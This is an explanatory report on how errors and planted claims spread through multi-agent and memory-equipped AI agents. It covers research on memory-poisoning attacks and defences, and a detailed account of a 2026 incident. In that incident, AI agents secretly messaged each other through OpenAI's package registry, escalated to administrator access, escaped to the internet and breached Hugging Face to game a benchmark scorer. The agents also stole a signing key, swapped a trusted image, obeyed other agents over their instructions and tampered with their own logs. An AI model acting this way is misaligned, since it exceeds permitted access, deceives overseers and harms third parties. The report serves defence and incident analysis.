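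The error does fade in the very long run, but the expected number of adopters in the chain first rises from 1 to 2.4. In Xie and colleagues' own fit for a chain, 92% of the agents held the code word by the end. A team that needs only a few steps may finish its work before the error dies out. Xie and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and it can make chains look safer than they are.

### What happened in the six frameworks

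LangChain and MetaGPT ran their agents in a chain. CrewAI and LangGraph each had a manager or supervisor at the hub. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read one shared conversation. The teams had three or four agents, with roles such as planner, coder and reviewer.

The researchers put a false claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the agent that started the work. By the end, every agent had adopted the claim in five of the six frameworks, and 89.2% had in LangChain. Reviewers on several teams didn't stop it. In the shared conversations, nearly every agent had the claim within three steps. In the hub-shaped teams, it spread to all the workers once the hub had it, and in the chains it moved one agent at a time.

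Where the claim was planted made a large difference in the two hub-shaped frameworks. A claim planted with the hub reached 100% in both, but one planted with a worker reached 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. This gap is much wider than in the worked example. The formula uses the same β for every link, but a real supervisor may accept claims from a worker less readily than a worker accepts claims from the supervisor.

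The 100% figures probably overstate how an ordinary mistake would spread, because models learn to follow their standing instructions. When the researchers put the bare claim in an ordinary message, it hardly ever reached the final result, except when MetaGPT worked on multi-step maths problems (46.7% of runs). When they made the message look official or urgent, the claim reached the final result in 77–100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI (32–52%). How far an error spreads therefore depends a lot on how authoritative it seems. A misread carton size has no authority on the supplier's page, but it may gain some once it is in the retailer's shared memory with no sign of doubt.

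The researchers also corrected the error at different times. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of polluted work, and one at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. These averages measure how much work there is to undo, not how often a late correction fails.

### Checking messages claim by claim

Xie and colleagues' defence sits between the agents and inspects each message before anyone else reads it. It needs no retraining and leaves the links between agents as they are. It works in four steps:

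1. A language model splits the message into single claims that can each be checked separately.
2. A small classifier compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. It passes a claim that the record supports, blocks one that the record contradicts and marks the rest as uncertain.
3. Uncertain claims either go through with a warning tag or get a fuller check, in which a language model compares them with a knowledge base. The fast mode skips the fuller check, the balanced mode uses it only for claims from hub agents, and the strict mode uses it for all uncertain claims.
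4. If a claim turns out to be false, the whole message goes back to its sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, the system removes the false claim and sends the rest, so that work can continue.

The researchers tested this in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, and compared it with three other defences:

| Defence | Final result free of the false claim | Free of it and usable | Tokens per good result | Seconds per good result |
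|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Safety filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Limits on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Claim checking, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checking, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checking, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The whole-message filter and the limits on handoffs kept the claim out mostly by preventing the team from finishing its job, while claim checking mostly let the team finish. The strict mode used almost three times as many tokens as the fast one to gain five percentage points, which is hard to justify for routine work. The fast mode did worse than its average against official-looking claims in LangGraph, keeping them out of only 58.3% of results.

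Detection did little to contain the false claim without blocking. With detection on but blocking off, only 3.1% of the results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

Even with blocking, the defence seems to slow the spread more than stop it. In LangGraph, the fast mode cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of adopters from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ was zero, so by the researchers' formula the claim would keep spreading if the agents worked longer.

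The defence doesn't need information about which claim the researchers planted, but it does need a source of correct answers, and here the researchers built the knowledge base themselves. If the knowledge base doesn't cover a false claim, the claim stays uncertain and goes through with a tag. The record of confirmed claims can also contain errors. In a separate test, one in five of the claims the classifier marked as supported were not, and in live use each would join the record. If the retailer's wrong carton size got in this way, the system would start blocking the correct size.

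### Why restarting an agent doesn't clear its memory

An agent's messages drop out of its context when a session ends, but its stored memory remains. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory in text files containing facts about the user, standing instructions and notes on each day's events. For every task, the software gives the model some of these files along with the request. The agent may edit the files as it works, so anything it writes in them can become part of the input to its next task.

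Restarting the agent empties its context window, but the new session loads the same files. Some load in every session, so an error in one can affect everything the agent does. Others load only when a search finds them relevant, so an error may go unused for a long time. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that a scheduled task or a different agent may also be the next to load the file.

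Storing an error can also make it more credible. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, note that stored memories often enter the system prompt, the part of the input that models trust most. An agent that would have treated a web page's content with suspicion when first reading it may therefore accept the same content later from memory.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, which covers 20 models, reports that false facts corrected themselves when they conflicted with what the model had learned in training, but planted preferences and personas did not. This self-correction wouldn't help the retailer, because no model learns in training how many kettles a particular supplier puts in a carton.

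A memory entry can also be correct for one user and wrong for another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that serve several people from one shared memory. For example, a user explains that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent stores this and later applies it to a colleague who means the calendar year. The researchers wrote 34 such conventions for two hospital databases and a simulated Slack workspace, then gave the agent related tasks that it could do correctly without them. The stored conventions made 57–71% of these later runs fail. In one of the hospital databases, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that the agent gave with no sign of a problem.

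### How a summary hides where a claim came from

In Yang and colleagues' example, the agent kept the rule but lost the condition attached to it. A summary can lose the source of a claim in the same way. "The web agent read on the supplier's page that a carton holds one kettle" may become "a carton holds one kettle", and later readers can't tell that the claim rests on one reading of one page.

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect with hostile language. They ran 200 pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. A model kept a running summary, and later agents read it along with the message they were answering. An automatic detector scored everything for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the alarm level.

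Every summary passed, but later replies still averaged 0.141 after a hostile start, compared with 0.001 after a neutral one. The summaries left out the insults but still conveyed conflict, and the gap was 0.097 even when the later agents saw only the summary.

Cleaning the messages before the model summarised them reduced the gap from 0.140 to less than 0.001, while cleaning the finished summary reduced it only to 0.086. The effect was about ten times smaller in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, so its size may vary a good deal. These results concern tone rather than fact, but the order of the steps probably matters for facts too, because a checker given only "kettles come singly" has no source to check it against.

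### Two experiments with poisoned memory

Das and colleagues tested how long a planted memory survives. They built an email assistant that reads one malicious message and stores part of it. The assistant then goes through up to 100 harmless sessions before the user mentions something private, such as income or health. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends those details to the attacker. The researchers tested four kinds of memory: a list that the agent edits, a store of facts extracted by a model, a searchable archive of past conversations, and a running history that drops its oldest text when full.

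After 100 harmless sessions, the attack succeeded in 80–100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the kind of memory, and in 15–85% with GPT-5-mini. The attack's success rate with Gemini, the only model tested at different delays, did not decline steadily over the 100 sessions. Results varied widely with the order of the harmless sessions, so small differences between memory types mean little.

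Zhang and colleagues studied false beliefs instead of stolen data. Their test set has 108 cases, each with a false memory, an inbox containing one malicious email, and a question the user asks in a later session. Their attack, MemGhost, counts as successful only if the agent stores the false memory without revealing this to the user and later acts on it. They trained the attack on 52 cases and tested it on the other 56. Against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 87.5% of the test cases when the agent was checking email in the background and in 75.0% when the user had asked it to check. Against an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% and 48.2%.

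Existing detectors mostly failed, and one that screened incoming emails missed 92% of the malicious ones. Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done worked much better, cutting the attack's full success rate from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4 and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6. But the GPT-5.4 agent stored the false memory in 68% of cases. The report gave the user a chance to notice, but someone still had to find and delete the entry.

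Both experiments measure deliberate attacks, using emails that software had refined to get past the model. An accidental error wouldn't be refined this way. The persistence is more relevant to accidents, because a memory store reloads whatever is in it. Tests within one session can miss this persistence. For example, *Plant, Persist, Trigger* reports that agents that resisted attacks within a single interaction were still vulnerable to content planted in an earlier one.

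### Separate stores and recorded sources

One defence is to give each agent or user a separate store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test by Mudgal and colleagues in which a pooled memory returned one user's entries to another. Splitting the store, filtering entries by owner, and checking ownership just before use each stopped this. The test was about leaks of private data, but a false entry in a pooled store would spread in the same way. Jing and colleagues' survey suggests that dividing memory may be more robust than filtering prompts.

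Separate memory stores don't stop an error that spreads another way. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines assistants that have private memories and no direct contact. One assistant reads a poisoned file, remembers its content and reproduces it in a document, which a second assistant then reads. The memory survey mentions agents that passed on goals through shared files after researchers disabled their memory. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), two robots each had their own call to the model. This stopped a bad input to one robot from affecting the other, but a robot still followed bad input of its own. That test had only five runs per condition.

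Agents with separate memory stores can't use what others have learned. Das and colleagues tested the more extreme case of an assistant with no memory. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it completed 18% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74–99% with the various kinds of memory. Separate stores should reduce task completion much less, since each agent keeps its own notes.

Das and colleagues also tested four ways of restricting a memory that stays in use. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the searchable archive:

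| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | None |
| Store only what the user wrote | 5% | 89% | The agent forgets its own earlier suggestions |
| Store nothing after reading email | 5% | 71% | The agent remembers nothing from those sessions |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Some entries lose their meaning |
| Label entries by source | 0% | 71% | The agent can't reply to email it has read |

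With source labels, the software marks a session as untrusted once the agent reads its inbox, and everything the agent stores after that gets the same mark. If a later session retrieves a marked entry, that session becomes untrusted too, and the software blocks all outgoing email. A summary written in an untrusted session is also marked, because the label depends on the session, not the wording. The researchers prove that the two-session attack can't succeed under these rules, but the proof doesn't cover an agent that finds a way to save untrusted content without the mark.

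This defence doesn't require deciding whether an entry is true. But the retailer gets all its product data from outside websites, so the same rules would block every order that depends on that data unless a person approved the order. If the web-reading agent misread a price list that the retailer trusted, there would be no mark.

A low attack rate can also mean that the model never tried the harmful action. *PerMIT* (2026), which presents a newer memory defence, therefore has the test software try to pass the planted address directly to the email tool. This tests the barrier even when the model doesn't attempt the harmful action.

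### Expiry and restoring an earlier version

Das and colleagues' running history discards its oldest text when it runs out of room, which gives some indirect evidence about expiry. The attack still worked after 100 sessions in every run with Gemini and in 60% of runs with GPT-5-mini. Discarding by length came too late to help, and it also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. With Gemini, this memory failed completely at one of the seven kinds of ordinary task, almost certainly the one that required recalling facts from about a million tokens earlier.

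A time limit could remove old entries sooner, but the bad entry would have to expire before anyone used it. The retailer's carton error led to an order within a day or so, and a limit that short would also delete most of what makes the memory useful. Expiry works better for errors that go unused for a while, or for data such as prices that the agent can easily look up again.

Even if the operator knows that an error entered the memory 100 sessions ago, restoring the version from before the error also deletes the good entries from those 100 sessions. Source labels could reduce this loss by letting the operator remove only entries from untrusted sessions, provided that the error came from one. Neither method corrects agents that have already read the bad entry. Zhan and colleagues' Airlock addresses that problem.

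### How far planted errors resemble real ones

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew what the error was. Xie and colleagues could calculate the share of agents that adopted a false claim because they knew which claim to look for. An operator who has only a strange order for kettles doesn't know what to search for. Xie and colleagues also observe that claims change as agents restate them, so even someone who knew the original wording might miss later versions.

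The researchers also selected cases in which an error could do visible harm. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidates and kept the 108 in which inserting the false memory directly changed the agent's behaviour. Yang and colleagues paired each convention with tasks it was likely to spoil. This is a sensible way to show that the stored entry caused the failure, but the success rates don't measure how often an average bad entry causes harm.

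Real faults may also be messier, with several occurring at once or one arising midway through the work in an agent that nobody was watching. A plain mistake may be harder to catch than an attack because it contains no suspicious instruction. I would therefore trust the findings about structure more than the percentages, because a hub reaches more agents than a worker does and a stored error outlasts a restart, whatever the error is.

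The defences differ in how much they depend on what the experimenters know about the error. Claim checking needs a knowledge base that contains the right answer, which is easy to arrange when the same people plant the error. Separate stores need no such knowledge. Source labels need only a decision about which sources to distrust, but someone has to make it before the fault occurs. That decision was easy in the email tests because every attack came through the inbox. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) and the other attack studies also start from content that the researchers planted. In a stricter test, one team would plant the errors, and a second team, without knowing what or where they were, would build the knowledge base and choose which sources to distrust.

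## The shared package registry at OpenAI, May to July 2026

In the spring of 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment began leaving one another notes in a shared software registry. Unlike the researchers in the experiments described above, OpenAI staff didn't know what to look for. They saw signs of the notes in May and June, and in early July they repaired the registry and resumed testing. A day later the agents had a new message board, and hundreds of them went on to break into Hugging Face. Where accounts of the incident conflict, the chronology below follows OpenAI's technical report of August 26.

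### One registry and one credential

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own sandbox, and in most runs the agents were supposed to work alone. They had no direct connection to the internet, although some could view web pages through a controlled service. Many tasks required them to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package registry made by JFrog. When an agent requested a package, the registry downloaded it from the internet and cached a copy for the next agent that needed it.

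This gave OpenAI one connection to guard instead of thousands, but it also linked sandboxes that were otherwise separate. Many runs logged in to the registry with the same credential, and Artifactory doesn't hide one user's activity from another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents could therefore see what others were installing before any of them had sent a message. After the incident, OpenAI brought in Wijk and Cotra from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved.

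### Notes left with ordinary access

On May 8, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on Google Drive files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through the registry, but wrote a file there in the process. On May 12, an agent in another run couldn't get a protein database file it needed, so it left a note in the registry asking other agents to upload it. The next day, more agents found such notes and began adding their own.

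OpenAI had given the agents a credential so that they could install packages, and the same credential let them write files. They didn't have to break into anything, so a check for unauthorised logins would have found nothing wrong.

Where this failure began is unclear. OpenAI's event log shows that an agent wrote a file to the registry as early as April 20. The origin could be that file, the impossible task of May 8, the note of May 12, or the decision to give every sandbox access to a writable store. Accounts of the first note also differ. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, reports that the same agent discovered it could write files and then left a note about it. OpenAI's technical report attributes the file and the first note to different agents, four days apart.

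By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the registry to reach the internet, with some help from tips on the message board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access, but the board and the shared credential stayed active.

### The alert of June 27

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the registry, and one created an account that would let them keep that access. The next day, a security tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scan to a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They also found that the agents were using the registry to pass messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

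The responders knew which test was involved, which shared resource the agents were using and what they were using it for. They apparently didn't know that the agents had become administrators the day before. Not knowing how much access the agents had gained was a reason to pause the run. The alert led to no reported change in that access, and the agents kept control of the registry for another week.

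One likely reason for the decision is that the agents' task in ExploitGym is to attack software, so a network scan that would be alarming in a payroll system can look like normal work. Communication between agents in separate sandboxes was a better sign of trouble, because nothing in the test required it.

### The outage and the repairs of July 5 and 6

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the registry and it went down. While restoring it on July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account, new repositories, and add-ons that could run commands. They took the registry offline, kept a copy of its storage, and revoked the agents' credentials. On July 5 and 6, they brought up a rebuilt registry, stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the flawed route to administrator access, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. OpenAI also reported the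 flaw to JFrog.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on the Black Hat talk, lists these repairs under July 4 and includes deleting the agents' messages among them. OpenAI's technical report dates the repairs to July 5 and 6. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a post published alongside that report, says the rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect.

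The responders' measures were sound for repairing a server that someone had broken into. The responders weren't trying to stop agents from communicating, because the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the board or why it mattered. The internal team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call responders had identified it on June 27. The people containing a failure may therefore lack information they need that others in their organization already have.

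After the repairs, agents in separate sandboxes could still reach the same registry, and the registry could still reach the internet. The models and the impossible tasks in ExploitGym had not changed. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt registry failed, but this showed only that those requests no longer worked. Testing resumed on July 7, and at 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached a public website through the registry again.

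### Another way to write to the same registry

Removing the shared credential closed the route that agents had used since May, but the rebuilt registry still let them create folders without logging in. On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible ExploitGym task discovered this and tried for hours to use it to solve the task. It then realised that other agents could read the folder names, and used a new folder's name to ask for help. Other agents soon replied in the same way.

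OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 UTC, while Wijk and colleagues date the first real message to about 23:00. The earlier entry was probably one of the agent's tests, since Wijk and colleagues report that the agent learned how to create folders seven hours before it asked for help.

Some agents also exchanged messages in other registry folders or in the labels attached to stored files. Others requested web pages with made-up names, which the registry cached where anyone could see them. A cache that shows users what others have requested can carry messages even if nobody has permission to write to it. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the registry, but the agents could have used these other channels if someone had blocked the board.

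The agents could also leave the registry altogether. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar case on DseWiki, a mostly dormant site about programming that anyone can edit. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that OpenAI's agents had used the site as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others how to reach a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers take this as a sign that OpenAI had shut the agents down. If they are right, shutting down the agents ended the activity after deleting their messages had failed to do so.

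### A model trained while the board existed

Rebuilding the registry didn't change the models. On June 11, when the message board was a month old, OpenAI began training the research model that drove most of the later attack, according to Willison. OpenAI's technical report confirms that this model trained while agents had the board and internet access through the registry.

This kind of training rewards a model for completing tasks. If an agent completes one by using a tip from another agent or a forbidden connection, the reward makes the model more likely to do the same in future. OpenAI later examined the reasoning agents wrote during one of this model's training runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Agents also became more likely to probe the systems around them.

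OpenAI concludes that training probably made it more obvious to the model that it could use the registry as a message board. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The agent that started the main board in July doesn't seem to have remembered the old one, since its written reasoning shows it working out the idea step by step. A direct test would compare two copies of the model, one saved before it encountered the board and one saved afterwards, by counting how often agents running on each copy started a new board in identical registries. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report such a test.

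If OpenAI is right, the model's weights were a shared resource that the repairs had not addressed. Every new agent started from the same weights, so it would have had the same tendency even with a clean registry.

### From a request for help to 700 attackers

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym after the restart. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them had used the main message board by July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 90% ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 more.

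Most of the discussion was about tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and 198 of them had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online, and it posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to release private data. After another agent confirmed the finding, the share of the board's agents working on Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

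A discovery spread quickly because every agent could read it directly, as in the shared conversations that Xie and colleagues tested. But this information was true, so checking messages against a list of known facts wouldn't have stopped it from spreading.

The attack faded before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same time. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Until Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, this shutdown had probably done more to slow the attack than any deliberate measure at OpenAI.

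### How the board changed what agents attempted

When an isolated agent uses up its computing budget, what it has learned is usually lost, but an agent on the board could pass its work on. The agent that had started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator.

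Agents also ran experiments that made sense only for a group. Some were willing to crash their own systems, and so fail their own tasks, to give the others useful information. The coordinator had certain agents recruit volunteers, preferably ones with little budget left. In one case, other agents persuaded a volunteer to end its run early even though it still had most of its budget.

Agents also came to treat messages from other agents as permission. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. A different agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were already taking part.

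Agents occasionally restrained each other. One asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. A few agents refused to join the attack. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to warn a human, and at most six that considered it.

Some agents also altered parts of the records of their own actions, although every case that the investigators found was a small test.

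The board may not have caused all of these changes. Agents that worked longer were more likely to find the board, and they also had more time to try risky approaches. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, but they ran no experiment comparing the group with a single agent.

### What the agents were looking for

The two investigations differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked it mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

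Their main evidence is that the agents already had the answers. Each ExploitGym task ends when the agent submits a secret code that is supposed to prove it has broken into the target. Within hours of starting the board, agents had found a way to produce these codes without solving the tasks. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they came to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to METR and Redwood, the agents then put nearly all their effort into getting past this check.

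OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their codes on July 9 and received full marks, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Most had several reasons, with the scorer the main one for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. These figures are rough, because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely and agents' written reasoning doesn't always reflect their motives.

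OpenAI's post also explains that most of the agents already had the right code and were worried about the scorer, which narrows the disagreement. Both sides agree that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and neither suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face.

OpenAI could stop the agents in the same way whatever their motive, but the motive affects what would prevent another attack. Keeping solutions off the internet could help if the agents wanted answers, but would achieve little if they wanted to know how the scorer worked. Letting agents report impossible tasks without penalty should help in either case.

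### How much the outside investigators could check

OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all of their data came from July 7 or later. Their scope excluded the training runs, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13, and the company's repairs. They spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they point out a removal.

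Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. The investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of their judgement calls. The AI agents that read most of the material for them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of what individual agents were thinking.

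OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI estimated that these covered only about 30% of what the agents had done in the attack. A simpler search, for any agent that had touched the main board, produced about 1,200 transcripts. Together, the two sets covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. An operator who wants to quarantine exposed agents should therefore start with every agent that used the shared resource, not just those that visibly misbehaved.

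### Material left in the cache

On July 13, agents broke into the registry again and stole its signing key, the secret it uses to confirm that an administrator's login is genuine. Six days later, agents in a separate test run found the key in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in. They also found the other material they needed to use the key, and made themselves administrators.

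Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that these agents ran on a different model. The model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, but had gone through different late-stage training. Like an error in an agent's stored memory, the stolen key remained available to whoever read the cache next, even if the agents that stole it had stopped running and had never sent anyone a message. Deleting the administrator accounts wouldn't have been enough either, because anyone with the key could create new credentials.

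Wijk and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem. After July 13, a later group of agents found the old message board and adopted its system of signed messages, but this was outside the period the investigators could study.

Another item in the cache could have spread the failure further. Starting on July 9, agents worked to replace a trusted software image in the registry with one they controlled, and they succeeded. Any later run that requested the trusted image could have received the agents' version and run it automatically, though OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. Someone still had to find and remove the substitute before a run requested that image.

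### The containment of July 19 to 25

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the registry. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents took control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud and gained administrator access to a research cluster. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

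At first, OpenAI didn't connect this with the attack on Hugging Face. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. By then, OpenAI had begun to contain it.

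| Step | Date | What OpenAI had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop ExploitGym runs, then block new ones | July 19–20 | Which test the activity came from |
| Deny all outgoing network access from the research sandboxes | July 20 | That agents were getting out |
| Block access to the registry, then remove it from the research environment | From July 20 | That agents were misusing it |
| Disable 311 repositories used for messages | July 20 | Which repositories held messages |
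| Remove 22 administrator accounts | July 20 | Which accounts the agents had created |
| Close two routes to greater access | July 20 | The technical flaw behind each route |
| Shut down all work with the research model's family and lock up the weights | By July 23 | Which models had taken part, and where the copies were |
| Stop all training and use of the main model and its descendants | July 25 | Which models came from it |

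None of these steps required OpenAI to know why the agents had attacked anyone. Only closing the two routes required a technical diagnosis. Disabling repositories and accounts required complete lists, because a single missed item could let the agents back in. The first three steps required the least knowledge, and OpenAI could have taken them on June 27, when its responders already knew which test and which shared resource were involved.

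The broad steps also blocked routes that nobody had found yet, because once the registry was gone, there was no way to write a message in it. But research work, including work unrelated to the incident, lost its usual source of software packages.

Even the broad steps depended on OpenAI knowing what was running, because shutting down a model requires an up-to-date list of every copy. Staff had reported by July 23 that all work with the model family had stopped, but on July 29 they found another saved version still in light use.

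OpenAI kept the locked weights instead of deleting them, which preserved evidence. But locking the main model made diagnosis harder, because while it was locked, neither the outside investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could run it to test explanations for its behaviour.

### OpenAI's security plan

OpenAI's plan covers research system security, monitoring, training and incident handling. The riskiest agents must now run inside virtual machines, which separate them more strongly from the host computer. They may not reach the internet even indirectly, except through a cached service for tasks that need it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these agents can reach. This addresses the weakness that remained after July 6, when the company repaired the registry but left it connected to both the sandboxes and the internet.

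When a monitor raises a serious alert, staff are now supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This new rule reverses the decision of June 27. OpenAI is also working on tools to stop a test automatically if nobody responds, and to halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once. The plan clarifies who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Under these rules, staff no longer have to understand a failure before they act, but false alarms will interrupt more research.

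OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read the agents' written reasoning in all training and tests that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had similar monitors before the incident but didn't use them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from this incident to improve detection of the same behaviour.

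OpenAI is also changing its training to reward agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These changes address the model's own tendency, which may persist even when the registry is clean.

OpenAI said that by late August some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, but its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) remained on hold. In early September, Nolan reported that OpenAI was rolling out Astra and planned to publish, within weeks, a voluntary framework for reporting similar incidents.

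The principle behind the plan is that each security goal should have several independent controls, so that one failure doesn't defeat them all. In July, OpenAI had sandboxes and network controls, but they weren't independent. On July 9, an agent broke out of its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got online through the registry, which those controls allowed it to reach.

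Suppose, for illustration, that each of two barriers stops 99% of attempts to get out. If they fail independently, only one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. But if both allow traffic to the same registry, an agent that controls the registry gets past both. Even independent barriers may not be enough against a large group. If 20,000 agents each try once, about two will get through, and those two can use a shared message board to tell the rest how they did it.

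The monitors may also be less independent than they seem, because they rely partly on what the model writes about its own reasoning. Nolan reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. If that decline continues, OpenAI will have to rely more on controls that don't depend on what the model writes, such as limits on the network and on what agents share.

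## Acting before the cause was established: Hugging Face and Anthropic in 2026

During the same attack, Hugging Face's staff could see that intruders were inside their systems, but not that the intruders were OpenAI's agents trying to do well on a test. Ten days later, Anthropic knew that its own agents had broken into other companies' systems, but it misjudged why.

### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

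Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, three days after the attack ended. The company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and it discovered the break-in when several alerts together pointed to one intrusion. By then the agents had been inside for about three days, according to Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services*.

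On July 27, Hugging Face followed up with a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the reasons it gave for the delay. Several security tools had raised alerts during the attack but rated them too low, so nobody saw how they fitted together. The agents' many failures also helped to hide their few successes. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's description of correlating thousands of faint signals while the agents kept trying new paths.

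The agents were most active on Saturday, July 11, when they took 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later recovered. That evening they stole a credential for a shared service account. An old setup error had given the account administrator rights over several of the company's internal clusters, which greatly increased the damage the agents could do. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

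### Closing the way in and replacing credentials

On July 13 the security team cut off network access, and the agents' last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC. Hugging Face also fixed the two flaws the agents had used to get in, both in the software that processes uploaded datasets.

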